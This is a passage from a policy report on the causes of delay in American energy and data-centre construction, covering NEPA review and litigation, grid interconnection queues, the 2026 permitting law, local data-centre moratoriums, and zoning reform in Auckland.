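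The mean review time may be a better guide to how much review slows the power supply than the median, which the Council on Environmental Quality prefers because it describes a typical review. That is because the slow reviews seem to include many large energy projects. *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, from the renewable-energy trade group ACORE, covers projects in FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates permits for major infrastructure. As of June 2024, the environmental impact statements for these projects had taken about four years on average. Nearly a third took more than 4.5 years, and half of those were for transmission lines.

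The White House's average of 4.5 years for an energy project matches the 2010–2018 mean for all impact statements, including those for forest plans and highways. If the figure comes from that mean, it is out of date and not specific to energy projects.

The official figures have other weaknesses. They leave out work done before the public notice, so an agency can appear faster by doing more of its studies early. They also leave out unfinished reviews and count pauses that the developer requested. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for impact statements, but many of the statements finished in 2024 had begun before the deadline took effect.

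The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. That is probably right for most projects, since few need the longest review. The argument is less convincing for interstate transmission lines, which often cross federal land and which a growing power system needs.

### How often do opponents sue?

*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson, 2023) covers 355 projects that completed an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of the projects in court before they were built, and 89% of those disputes included a claim under NEPA, the federal environmental review law. They challenged almost two-thirds of the solar projects, half of the pipelines, 38% of the wind farms and 31% of the transmission lines.

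Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, published newer figures in July 2025. According to Joule Post, it found that among projects with full impact statements, opponents had sued over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects. Bennon and Wilson had found the opposite, with more lawsuits against solar than wind. Each study probably had few projects of each type, so neither is a reliable guide to which technology attracts more lawsuits.

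Resources for the Future also found that challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for unchallenged ones. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, reports a much longer delay. It reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022, and found that litigation delayed the challenged energy projects by an average of 3.9 years, although agencies won 71% of those challenges.

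The 3.9-year figure almost certainly overstates the construction time lost. The institute measured the time from the publication of a review to the end of the appeal. A developer can often keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge orders a halt, although lenders may refuse to pay for construction until the case ends. The sample also leaves out disputes that never reached an appeals court, which tend to be shorter.

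### Do lawsuits cause the delay?

Lawsuits may not explain all of the 15-month difference that Resources for the Future found. Opponents have most reason to challenge large projects in sensitive places, and these might have taken longer anyway because they need more permits and more construction. A fairer comparison would match projects with and without lawsuits by size, location and local opposition.

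Comparisons of projects that reached operation also understate the effect of lawsuits. They leave out projects that developers abandoned because of a lawsuit, and they don't count the delay that the threat of litigation causes for projects that nobody sues. ACORE points out that agencies lengthen their reviews to make them "litigation-proof".

If lawsuits caused the full 15 months, and half of wind projects with impact statements were challenged in court, the average delay for those projects would be 7.5 months. With a third of solar projects challenged, the average would be five months. Ending all of these lawsuits would cut the average time from about 45 months to 38 for wind projects and from 43 to 38 for solar. These savings would be useful, but far smaller than the multi-year delays in the worst cases.

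A lawsuit ties up the money a solar developer has already spent on land, studies and deposits. Most of a solar farm's cost is for panels, equipment and construction, and a cautious developer can put off that spending. Joule Post suggests that a lawsuit leaves the whole cost of a 500-megawatt solar farm, about $845 million, earning nothing for 15 months, but few developers would have spent that much before the challenge ended.

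### Waiting to connect to the grid

Before a new power plant can connect, the grid operator studies whether its output would overload existing lines and what new equipment the connection would need. Requests to connect wait in an interconnection queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,290 gigawatts of generation and storage in American queues at the end of 2024, nearly twice the installed capacity of all the country's power plants at the time.

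Most of this capacity will never be built. Developers often submit several requests before deciding which site to use, and drop projects that turn out to need expensive upgrades. In an earlier edition of its research, the laboratory found that 14% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. If the same share of the current queue were built, it would add about 320 gigawatts.

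The median project built between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from its request to operation, according to the laboratory's figures in Joule Post. Projects built between 2000 and 2007 typically took less than two years. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, the process has grown to more than eight years. These times include construction and any months a developer spent looking for customers or money, so the grid operator is not responsible for all of the wait.

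Rules for sharing the cost of grid upgrades can lengthen the wait caused by a physical shortage of grid capacity. Suppose three solar farms need a $90 million substation upgrade and agree to pay $30 million each. If one developer drops out, the other two must pay $45 million each. If that makes a second project unprofitable and its developer also withdraws, the third is left with the whole $90 million bill. The grid operator may have to repeat its studies after each withdrawal.

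The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, tried to reduce this problem in 2023. It told grid operators to study requests in groups, charge larger deposits and give priority to projects that are ready to build. AI could plausibly carry out the studies in hours, and robots could build substations faster, but that would not settle who should pay for the substations.

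Grid studies and environmental reviews often happen at the same time. A developer who starts the permit and the grid connection together waits only as long as the slower one takes. If the permit takes 2.5 years and the connection takes three, cutting the permit time to one year saves no time overall, because the developer still waits three years for the grid. A lawsuit that adds 15 months to the permit brings it to 3.75 years, and so delays the project by nine months.

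This is also why reforming environmental review alone might disappoint its supporters. Where the grid connection takes longer than the permit, a faster permit helps only if the connection speeds up too.

### Connecting a power plant in Texas

Texas runs most of its grid separately from the rest of the country, and FERC has little authority over it. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses an approach called "connect and manage". It mainly studies whether a plant can connect safely at its own location. If distant lines become congested later, ERCOT tells some plants to reduce their output. Most other regions study the effect on the wider network before a plant connects, and the developer may have to wait and pay for upgrades far from its site.

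The difference can be large for a developer. A hypothetical 200-megawatt solar farm could produce 438,000 megawatt-hours a year and sell them at $30 each. If congestion forced it to give up 5% of its output, it would lose about $660,000 a year. Under the other approach, it might have to pay $40 million for network upgrades and wait several years for a utility to build them. Many developers would rather accept the lost sales.

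Connect and manage also has drawbacks. Each new plant worsens congestion for nearby plants, and a developer cannot know how much output it will lose in ten years' time. Texas also charges electricity customers for most upgrades to the shared network, so households pay part of what developers save through their bills.

Texas has led the country in new solar capacity in recent years, partly for reasons other than its connection rules. Almost all of its land is private, so few projects need permission from a federal land agency, and developers do not need a state siting permit for a solar or wind farm. The state also has plenty of sun, wind and flat land.

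Texas has also planned major transmission lines before the power plants that would use them. In 2005 its legislature told regulators to choose zones for wind power and have lines built to them. Utilities completed roughly 3,600 miles of lines by early 2014 at a cost of about $7 billion. The programme took more than eight years, even with one state in charge and little federal involvement.

### Nuclear plants and changing rules

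Rules that change during construction can be worse than a long wait at the start, because by then builders have spent most of the money. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed new safety requirements on reactors still under construction. Builders had to redesign systems and sometimes remove finished work, while interest built up on their loans.

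Regulation explains only part of the rise in nuclear costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants over five decades. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor equipment, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to keep radiation in during an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules caused only part of that increase. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected.

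Capable machines could therefore help nuclear power more than a solar farm stuck in a queue. But even with cheap labour, builders would still have to wait for regulators to approve design changes. Since 1989, companies have been able to seek a licence that covers a reactor's design, construction and operation before they build it. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were the first completed under such a licence. They still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, after many engineering and construction problems.

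### The Supreme Court tells judges to defer

Much of the evidence on energy lawsuits predates *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 May 2025. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A federal board had approved the line after preparing an impact statement, but an appeals court ruled that the board should have studied more of the harm from extra oil drilling and refining.

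The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that the board did not have to study the effects of separate oil wells and refineries that other companies would run. The Court also told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how much a review covers and how detailed it is. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) explains that judges ask whether the agency acted reasonably, and they do not have to agree with its decision.

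The ruling should shorten reviews as well as lawsuits, because an agency that expects judges to accept its choice of topics has less reason to write thousands of pages about remote effects. Waters reports that FERC has since dropped or changed one of its requirements for environmental analysis, partly because of the ruling. Bookbinder, a critic of the new permitting law, says judges had already become much more reluctant to cancel permits over poor reviews, because the agency usually reaches the same decision again.

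### The 2026 permitting law

Congress went further than the court in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Senate had passed it by 62 to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. The table lists its main changes to lawsuits and water permits, as Joule Post and Bookbinder describe them.

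| Subject | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a NEPA lawsuit | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Court finds a flawed review | It could cancel the approval or stop construction | The agency corrects the review while the approval stays in force |
| Who may sue | Anyone the decision harmed, over any issue raised in comments | People facing "direct harm" who raised the same issue in their own comments |
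| Temporary court order to stop work | Possible for a likely NEPA violation | Not for a NEPA violation alone |
| Nationwide Clean Water Act permits | Last five years | Last ten years |
| State refusal of a water-quality certificate | Possible on broad grounds | Needs clear and convincing evidence |

The shorter deadline may matter least, though it has attracted the most attention. Bookbinder says plaintiffs already file as quickly as they can, and that 150 days is plenty of time for anyone who took part in the review. The deadline mainly removes the small risk of a very late lawsuit.

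The limit on what courts can order should make a much bigger difference. Until now, a developer who built during a lawsuit risked losing its permit halfway through. Under the new law, judges can send a poor review back to the agency, but the project's approval "shall remain in effect" in the meantime. Lenders should therefore be more willing to finance a project before the case is over. The Senate sponsors kept this provision when they revised the bill (Bookbinder 2026, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*).

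After the change, a judge can still temporarily stop work on a project over a violation of another law, such as the Endangered Species Act, but the plaintiff must now show a "substantial likelihood" of winning.

Under the law, challenges move to the federal appeals court for the area where the project is located, according to Joule Post, but a summary of the revised bill by Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees (ENR and EPW) lists several exceptions. Cases about agency regulations, or about projects under the Natural Gas Act or the Federal Power Act, go to the appeals court in Washington, DC. Many gas pipeline cases will therefore still be heard in Washington.

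According to the same summary, the requirement to comment before suing does not apply to projects whose comment periods took place before the law, so it will take time to affect many lawsuits.

The law also reduces the number of projects that need review and changes how agencies decide. As introduced, the bill let agencies combine several exemptions to cover one project and accept an equivalent state or tribal review in place of a federal one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). It also let developers ask for a full impact statement when a shorter assessment would do, which they might want because the full statement is harder to challenge. Exempt work includes some gas pipeline activities, geothermal tests and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million (Johansson, *BAAJA and NEPA*, 2026).

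The bill as introduced set unusual penalties for missed deadlines. Senior staff responsible for a late review had to spend at least half of their working week fixing the problem, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business. The revised bill kept the travel rule and made clear that it could apply to the head of the Army Corps of Engineers. Bookbinder notes that it is unclear whether such penalties would survive a constitutional challenge.

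Federal agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so nobody can yet measure the law's effect on review times.

### Supporters, Earthjustice and permits that last

Supporters say the bill would make it easier to predict when a project will be approved and whether the approval will last. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) argues that it sets firm deadlines, stops years of lawsuits from killing approved projects and guarantees that a permit will hold. Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive permitting bill yet, and expects it to help build lines between regions and connect new power plants faster. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) supports an exemption from longer reviews for fitting better wires to existing power lines and for upgrading existing gas pipelines.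 Both kinds of work reuse land that already has energy infrastructure.

The guarantee that permits will hold addresses the risk that the government will halt a project it has already approved. In August 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80% complete and had all its federal permits. A judge let construction resume a month later. Developers who fear such orders may demand higher returns or not build, even if they can get permits quickly.

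The *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) by Earthjustice, an environmental law group, praises the parts of the law that would expand the grid and help clean energy. It objects that the guarantee covers all kinds of projects with federal permits, including mines and fossil-fuel plants, and makes it very hard for a later government to respond to new evidence of harm. The exceptions are narrow, and none applies when a new administration concludes that an earlier one granted a permit illegally.

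Earthjustice also objects to the limits on courts. Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that without meaningful remedies, NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith. Bookbinder imagines an agency approving a coal plant based on a two-page impact statement. A court could order the agency to do more work, but the plant would keep its permit.

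Supporters and critics therefore largely agree that the law will speed up federal approval, but they disagree about what the country loses in exchange. If Sankar and Bookbinder are right that agencies can safely do very little, NEPA could add little time to a project, but it would also provide less protection. Agencies might instead keep writing careful reviews, because their staff value them or because other laws require much of the same information.

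The benefit to the grid is also uncertain. In the middle case of a Rhodium Group analysis that the bill's sponsors cite, the law would reduce power-sector emissions in 2040 by an estimated 3%. Bookbinder considers this too little to justify the law. But emissions are a poor measure of construction speed, since a law that helps both gas plants and wind farms could greatly increase construction with little change in emissions. The estimate also leaves out the effects of the permit guarantee.

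### Power lines and the states

States can block a power line even if every federal agency approves it. Grain Belt Express, a proposed line of about 800 miles, would carry wind power east from Kansas through Missouri and Illinois. Missouri's regulators rejected it in 2015 and again in 2017, partly because they doubted the state would gain enough, and approved it only in 2019. Each state may reasonably ask how its residents will benefit, but one state's refusal can stop a line that would help the whole region.

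Congress had already let FERC approve some transmission lines after a state refuses or delays, but only in corridors that the Department of Energy has designated. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026), the new law expands federal authority over interstate transmission. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the revised text that the sponsors proposed before the vote, has sections on transmission permits, regional planning and faster interconnection queues. Another section bans rights of first refusal, which let an existing utility claim a new line before competitors can bid.

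These changes could matter more to a rapidly growing economy than shorter reviews, because they deal with the grid as well as the paperwork. They will take time to work, since planners still have to choose routes and divide the costs between regions, and landowners can contest the taking of their land.

The law leaves most decisions about where to put power plants to states and local governments. None of the section headings in the revised Senate text concerns local zoning, and states can still require their own environmental reviews. Opponents who can no longer stop a project under NEPA may therefore turn to a county board or a state court.

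Those local decisions already stop many projects. In *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers* (Robi Nilson, Ben Hoen and Joe Rand, 2024), developers reported that over the previous five years they had cancelled about a third of the projects for which they had sought siting permission, and that about half had faced delays of at least six months. They named local rules, grid connections and community opposition as the leading causes. Developers have an interest in blaming others for failed projects, but their answers suggest that faster federal approval would leave many of the obstacles in place.

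## Are local rules slowing AI data centres?

AI data centres hold the computer chips that train and run AI systems. Their builders have enormous budgets and want to build quickly, but in 2026 hundreds of American towns and counties tried to pause or ban data centres. Local restrictions have so far delayed only a small share of the data centres due to open by the end of 2027. They could matter more in 2028, because most of the capacity planned for that year is not yet under construction.

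Developers measure a data centre's size by how much power it can use. The biggest AI sites now need at least a gigawatt, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### The restrictions of 2026

Local governments had adopted more than 300 data-centre moratoriums by the end of October, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). They passed 173 in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025.

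Other counts differ because they use different definitions. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) listed 222 moratoriums in April, but 50 had already ended or been replaced, and the list included pauses on solar farms, wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mining. *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble* reports that Interconnected's own tracker counted 55 active data-centre moratoriums in April and 183 later in the year. Both the trackers and the monthly figures indicate a very steep rise.

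Most local moratoriums are pauses that give officials time to write rules, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). The pause lasts four months in Marshalltown, Iowa; 18 months in Santa Fe County, New Mexico; and through the end of 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas. A few places have banned data centres permanently, including St. Charles, Missouri, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

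State governments have acted too. New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause on large data centres (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) covers the later measures in Texas and Oregon.

| State | What it paused | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Permits for sites using 50 megawatts or more | From 14 July 2026, for up to a year |
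| Texas | New grid connections, during an audit | From 3 August 2026 |
| Texas | Environmental permits | 21 September to 17 November 2026 |
| Oregon | Use of state land, then air and water-discharge permits too | Permits from 9 October 2026 to 1 July 2027 |

Many places voted on data centres on 3 November 2026. By the next day, voters had decided 47 local measures that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, according to Ballotpedia figures in Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results probably exaggerate national hostility. But the issue also featured in statewide races. *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (Khanna, 2026) reports that Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or restrain data centres.

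### Checking each project

The number of moratoriums is a poor measure of how much construction they stop, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction, checked the projects in the affected areas one by one. In October 2026 it found that these areas had about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, but that only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be delayed. It expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

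A moratorium often has no effect because nobody plans to build in the area it covers. Boise, Idaho, banned new "mega data centers" in November, when it had no applications to build one. Maine had less than five megawatts of data centres planned when its legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, which the governor vetoed. A city's moratorium also does not normally apply to land just outside the city limits.

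Other projects lie inside the area but do not need the approval that officials have stopped giving. A developer that already has its zoning and building permits can usually keep working when a town stops accepting new applications. Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, has stopped accepting rezoning and building-permit applications for data centres, but this does not stop a project that has already received both approvals.

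The pause may also end before the project needs the approval. Suppose a town adopts a six-month moratorium in August, and a developer plans to finish its designs and apply for a building permit the following March. The moratorium expires in February, so the developer loses no time unless the town extends it or adopts rules that the project cannot meet.

### What the audit leaves out

The audit excludes the pause on environmental permits in Texas, the largest American market for data centres. Permitting may have continued during the pause, as two campaign groups identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the governor ordered it (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state regulator said it was complying with the order (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). It resumed issuing permits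 after eight weeks, so the pause probably did little lasting damage. The separate audit of grid connections is adding months to some Texas projects, according to Davis and Olson.

Like the studies of housing and energy lawsuits, the audit leaves out projects that developers never proposed, perhaps because they expected a ban. This omission may matter less for data centres, since total construction is still rising quickly.

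SemiAnalysis's estimate of delayed capacity also rose by about half in a month, from 1.5 of about 20 gigawatts in September to 2.3 gigawatts in October. It still expected almost 90% of the capacity in moratorium areas to stay on schedule.

SemiAnalysis has an interest in defending its forecasts, which it sells to technology companies and investors. But it also has good reason to find real delays, because its customers risk money on those forecasts. It checks permits and satellite images for each site, which is more informative than counting moratoriums.

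### Why Data Center Watch finds more disruption

Data Center Watch, which tracks political opposition to American data centres, gives a much gloomier picture. Its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) announced the group's research on the second quarter of 2026 and linked to press reports that valued disrupted projects at $68 billion.

Data Center Watch's totals cover many kinds of opposition, including zoning disputes and lawsuits, while the SemiAnalysis audit covers only projects in areas with moratoriums. It also counts projects at their announced value, even if the developer has no customer, electricity supply or money to build them. SemiAnalysis leaves most such projects out of its near-term forecasts.

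A tally of blocked projects can also count the same data centre more than once. Suppose a developer proposes a $10 billion data centre in one county, withdraws it, fails again in a second county and builds it in a third. The tally could reach $20 billion, even though the country still gets the whole data centre, perhaps a year late.

Dollar totals are hard to convert into capacity. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, mention a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Texas that will cost more than $10 billion, probably excluding chips. At about $8 billion per gigawatt, Data Center Watch's $68 billion total would pay for roughly 8 gigawatts. With chips included, a gigawatt can cost around $50 billion, and the same sum would pay for only 1.4. The total may therefore represent more or less capacity than the 2.3 gigawatts in the SemiAnalysis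 audit.

Some older figures are still circulating. McGuireWoods, a law firm, wrote that by August 2026 local bans and restrictions had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. Data Center Watch published the same total in 2025 for a period ending that March, before nearly all of the current moratoriums existed. Of that total, $46 billion was for delayed projects, which developers might still build.

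### Two years lost in New Mexico

Legal obstacles can seriously damage a well-funded project. Project Jupiter is a $165 billion data-centre campus planned for Oracle, the software company, in southern New Mexico. In June 2026 Oracle told investors it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

The campus was to have two gas-fired power plants of its own. A plant that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year faces stricter federal review, so the developer asked for limits of 248.90 tons at one plant and 249.97 at the other. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the regulators ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

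Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But the fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and staff at FERC, the federal energy regulator, objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. In May, FERC began a full review instead of granting the quick approval the pipeline company had wanted.

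A shortage of equipment contributed to the delay. The original application listed two makes of turbine so that the developer could use whichever it could buy. But most of the expected delay comes from the pipeline's route and approvals. Faster construction crews would not help with this, because they cannot lay pipe on land they have no permission to enter.

### How long data centres take to build

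Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the largest data centres using satellite images and public documents. In 2025 it estimated that the biggest American sites would take about one to four years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity, with some needing two years or less. By comparison, Micron's first chip factory in Clay should take about four years from groundbreaking to its first wafers.

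These times leave out the search for land, most permits and the agreement to supply electricity. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years from buying the land to delivering a data centre. If construction takes two of those years, the earlier steps take at least as long.

Projects can also run late for reasons other than local rules. DataOne, a developer new to the United States, planned to build the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who mention no permit problems, estimate that it took ten or eleven. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and crews took much longer to install the cooling and electrical systems than to put up the building.

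Data-centre projects were often late before most of the moratoriums began. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to figures from the research firm Sightline Climate in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). At the time, the firm was tracking only nine cancelled projects.

### xAI in Memphis

Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, was one of the fastest large data centre builds on record. Elon Musk's company xAI began converting a former appliance factory for it in 2024. According to xAI, the first 100,000 chips were in place after 122 days, and the company doubled that number in another 92 days. Because xAI used an existing industrial building, it didn't have to construct a new one and probably avoided a long zoning process.

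The local grid could not supply enough power quickly enough, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without an air permit. The county health department said turbines that stayed in one place for less than a year did not need one. Opponents disagreed, and worried about pollution in nearby neighbourhoods, where most residents are Black and the air was already poor.

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the site, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said it intended to sue. The health department approved the 15 turbines on 2 July, about a year after the first turbines at the site started running. xAI removed others as its grid supply grew.

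The dispute therefore did little to slow the data centre. If xAI had waited for the permit before using any turbines, it would have gone without most of their output for up to a year. Its speed depended partly on a disputed reading of the law, under which portable turbines are exempt from air permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected that reading in January 2026, so other companies may find it harder to do the same.

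For its second Memphis data centre, xAI placed turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let them run as temporary equipment. Opponents objected there too. In October 2026, Memphis's council split 6–6 over an 18-month moratorium on data centres, then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5.

### Law and equipment shortages

Many data centres would still have to wait even if every local restriction were lifted. The table shows waiting times that Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in June 2026.

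| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection in several metropolitan areas | 7–10 years |
| A key component of large transformers | 3–5 years |
| Main products of GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | 3–4 years |
| Most other critical electrical equipment | More than 1 year |

These waits are far longer than most local moratoriums. GE Vernova makes gas turbines, so a developer that cannot get a grid connection may face another long queue if it tries to generate its own power. New factories will take years to help. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

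Builders can often prepare for an equipment shortage in ways that do not work for a local ban, because they cannot reserve a permit from a town that has stopped accepting applications. Large technology companies order transformers before they have finished designing a site, and buyers of on-site power equipment commonly pay 10–15% of the price in advance to reserve a place in the queue. Builders can also turn to Chinese suppliers.

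Workers are scarce too. Some companies pay higher wages and provide housing for crews at remote sites such as Abilene, Texas. Others have more of the data centre assembled in factories, so they need fewer electricians and other skilled workers on site. Contractors report that data centres have increased competition for labour, although the shortage has not prevented very rapid growth.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect the world to add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, about as much as it had built in total up to 2024. More than 24 gigawatts were already at an advanced stage in October, at just 40 sites. They think chips, including memory, could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. In that case, a moratorium that delays one data centre might not reduce total computing, since the owner could install the same chips elsewhere.

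For data centres opening by the end of 2027, shortages of power, equipment and perhaps chips seem to matter more than local rules. Full automation could make local rules the bigger obstacle. Machines that built more turbine factories and chip plants would shorten the queues for equipment, but a site like Project Jupiter would still need permission for its pipeline. Some of the longest waits involve both shortages and rules, because a new grid connection may need both a transformer and approval for a power line.

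### The risk to 2028

SemiAnalysis is less confident about 2028. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts of capacity that year, but builders had not started on most of it by November 2026. In the 20 states with the most capacity due in 2027, builders had already started on about three-quarters of that capacity.

Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the 2028 total, or about 18 gigawatts. The state resumed issuing environmental permits for data centres on 17 November, two weeks after Governor Greg Abbott lost his bid for re-election (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). His successor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on a moratorium that would last until the legislature passed new protections for communities and household electricity bills. The legislature's regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027. If Hinojosa imposed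 the moratorium on taking office in January and lifted it when the session ended, it would last about four months. It could last longer if approvals had to wait for the new laws to take effect.

Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that about 30 gigawatts of the data centre capacity due in 2028 was in states where a candidate had proposed a pause. This is an upper limit on what the pauses could delay if all those candidates won, since many projects would already have their permits or could wait for a short pause to end.

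SemiAnalysis is less worried about conditions on new data centres, because a developer can usually afford to pay for grid upgrades, change its cooling system or compensate local residents. Pennsylvania's new rules are stricter. The state will not issue permits without the local government's consent, so a council can refuse a project whatever the developer offers.

### Choosing somewhere else

Developers have more choice about where to build data centres than homes or railways. Housing for people who want to live in San Francisco has to be built there, but a data centre that trains AI systems can be hundreds of miles from its users, as long as it has electricity, cooling and a fast data connection. Large developers keep several possible sites and, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, often withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose, then try a county more likely to approve it.

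A data-centre developer with five possible sites needs only one of them, whereas California's railway needed all of the roughly 400 properties for its first construction contract. If each site has a 50% chance of refusal, independently of the others, the chance that all five are refused is about 3%. If opposition spreads and each site's chance of refusal rises to 80%, the chance that all five are refused rises to about 33%. The first few hundred moratoriums may therefore have little effect on national construction, and later ones a much larger effect.

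When a state government makes the decision, it can block several sites at once. If a developer's five sites are all in Texas, one order from the governor can stop them all. Developers can spread their sites across several states, but a limited number of places have enough spare electricity, and every new statewide pause sends more developers to those that remain.

Other industries vary in how freely they can choose their location. Chip factories, battery plants and robot makers can also choose among sites, and state governments often compete to attract them. Mines have to go where the minerals are, and ports need a suitable coast. Power lines can avoid one county only by crossing another. An economy growing as fast as the data-centre industry would need all of these, so how easily data centres have avoided local rules is a poor guide to how quickly everything else could expand.

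## How much faster is building when rules are lifted?

Data-centre developers can often avoid strict rules by building elsewhere, so places that have lifted their rules are a more direct test of how much those rules slow construction. Lasting reforms in Auckland and California show how much more people build after rules are lifted, and emergency projects show how quickly builders can finish one job when a government badly wants it done.

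### Auckland allows denser housing

In November 2016 Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, began allowing denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land, a change known as upzoning. The table shows what owners could build by right under the new plan. The city left the limits roughly unchanged in the Single House zone.

| Zone | Storeys | Share of plot a building may cover | Homes per plot |
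|---|---|---|---|
| Single House | 2 | 35% | 1 |
| Mixed Housing Suburban | 2 | 40% | 3 |
| Mixed Housing Urban | 3 | 45% | 3 |
| Terrace Housing and Apartments | 5 | 50% | No limit |

*The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) compares building permits in upzoned areas with permits in other residential areas. Before upzoning, the upzoned areas had 1,400 to 1,900 more permits a year, and this difference stayed steady even as building picked up across the city. After upzoning, the difference grew every year.

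Some of that growth came from builders moving their projects to upzoned areas. If a developer builds ten houses in an upzoned suburb rather than in one that kept the old limits, the difference in construction between the two suburbs grows by 20 houses, although the city gains none. To allow for this, Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips extended the 2010–2015 trend in the areas without upzoning and treated any later shortfall as building that had moved. The published version of their paper puts the gain at 21,808 permits over five years, or about 4% of the city's homes, according to Donovan and Maltman's *Dispelling myths* (2024).

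The economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm reject this result in Fresh Economic Thinking's *The Auckland myth*. They argue that a curve fits the years before the reform better than a straight line, and that extending the curve cuts the gain to about 4,500 permits. The study they criticise also leaves out permits from "special housing areas", a programme that began in 2013. When Murray and Helm add these permits, the sudden rise in 2016 disappears. They also point to a similar building boom in Wellington, which they say did not upzone.

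Donovan and Maltman argue persuasively that the special housing areas were an early part of the reform, because developers there could already use a draft of the new rules if they included some cheaper homes. A follow-up paper that included these areas and dated the reform from 2013 estimated a larger gain. Wellington is also a poor comparison because it reformed its own zoning during the period.

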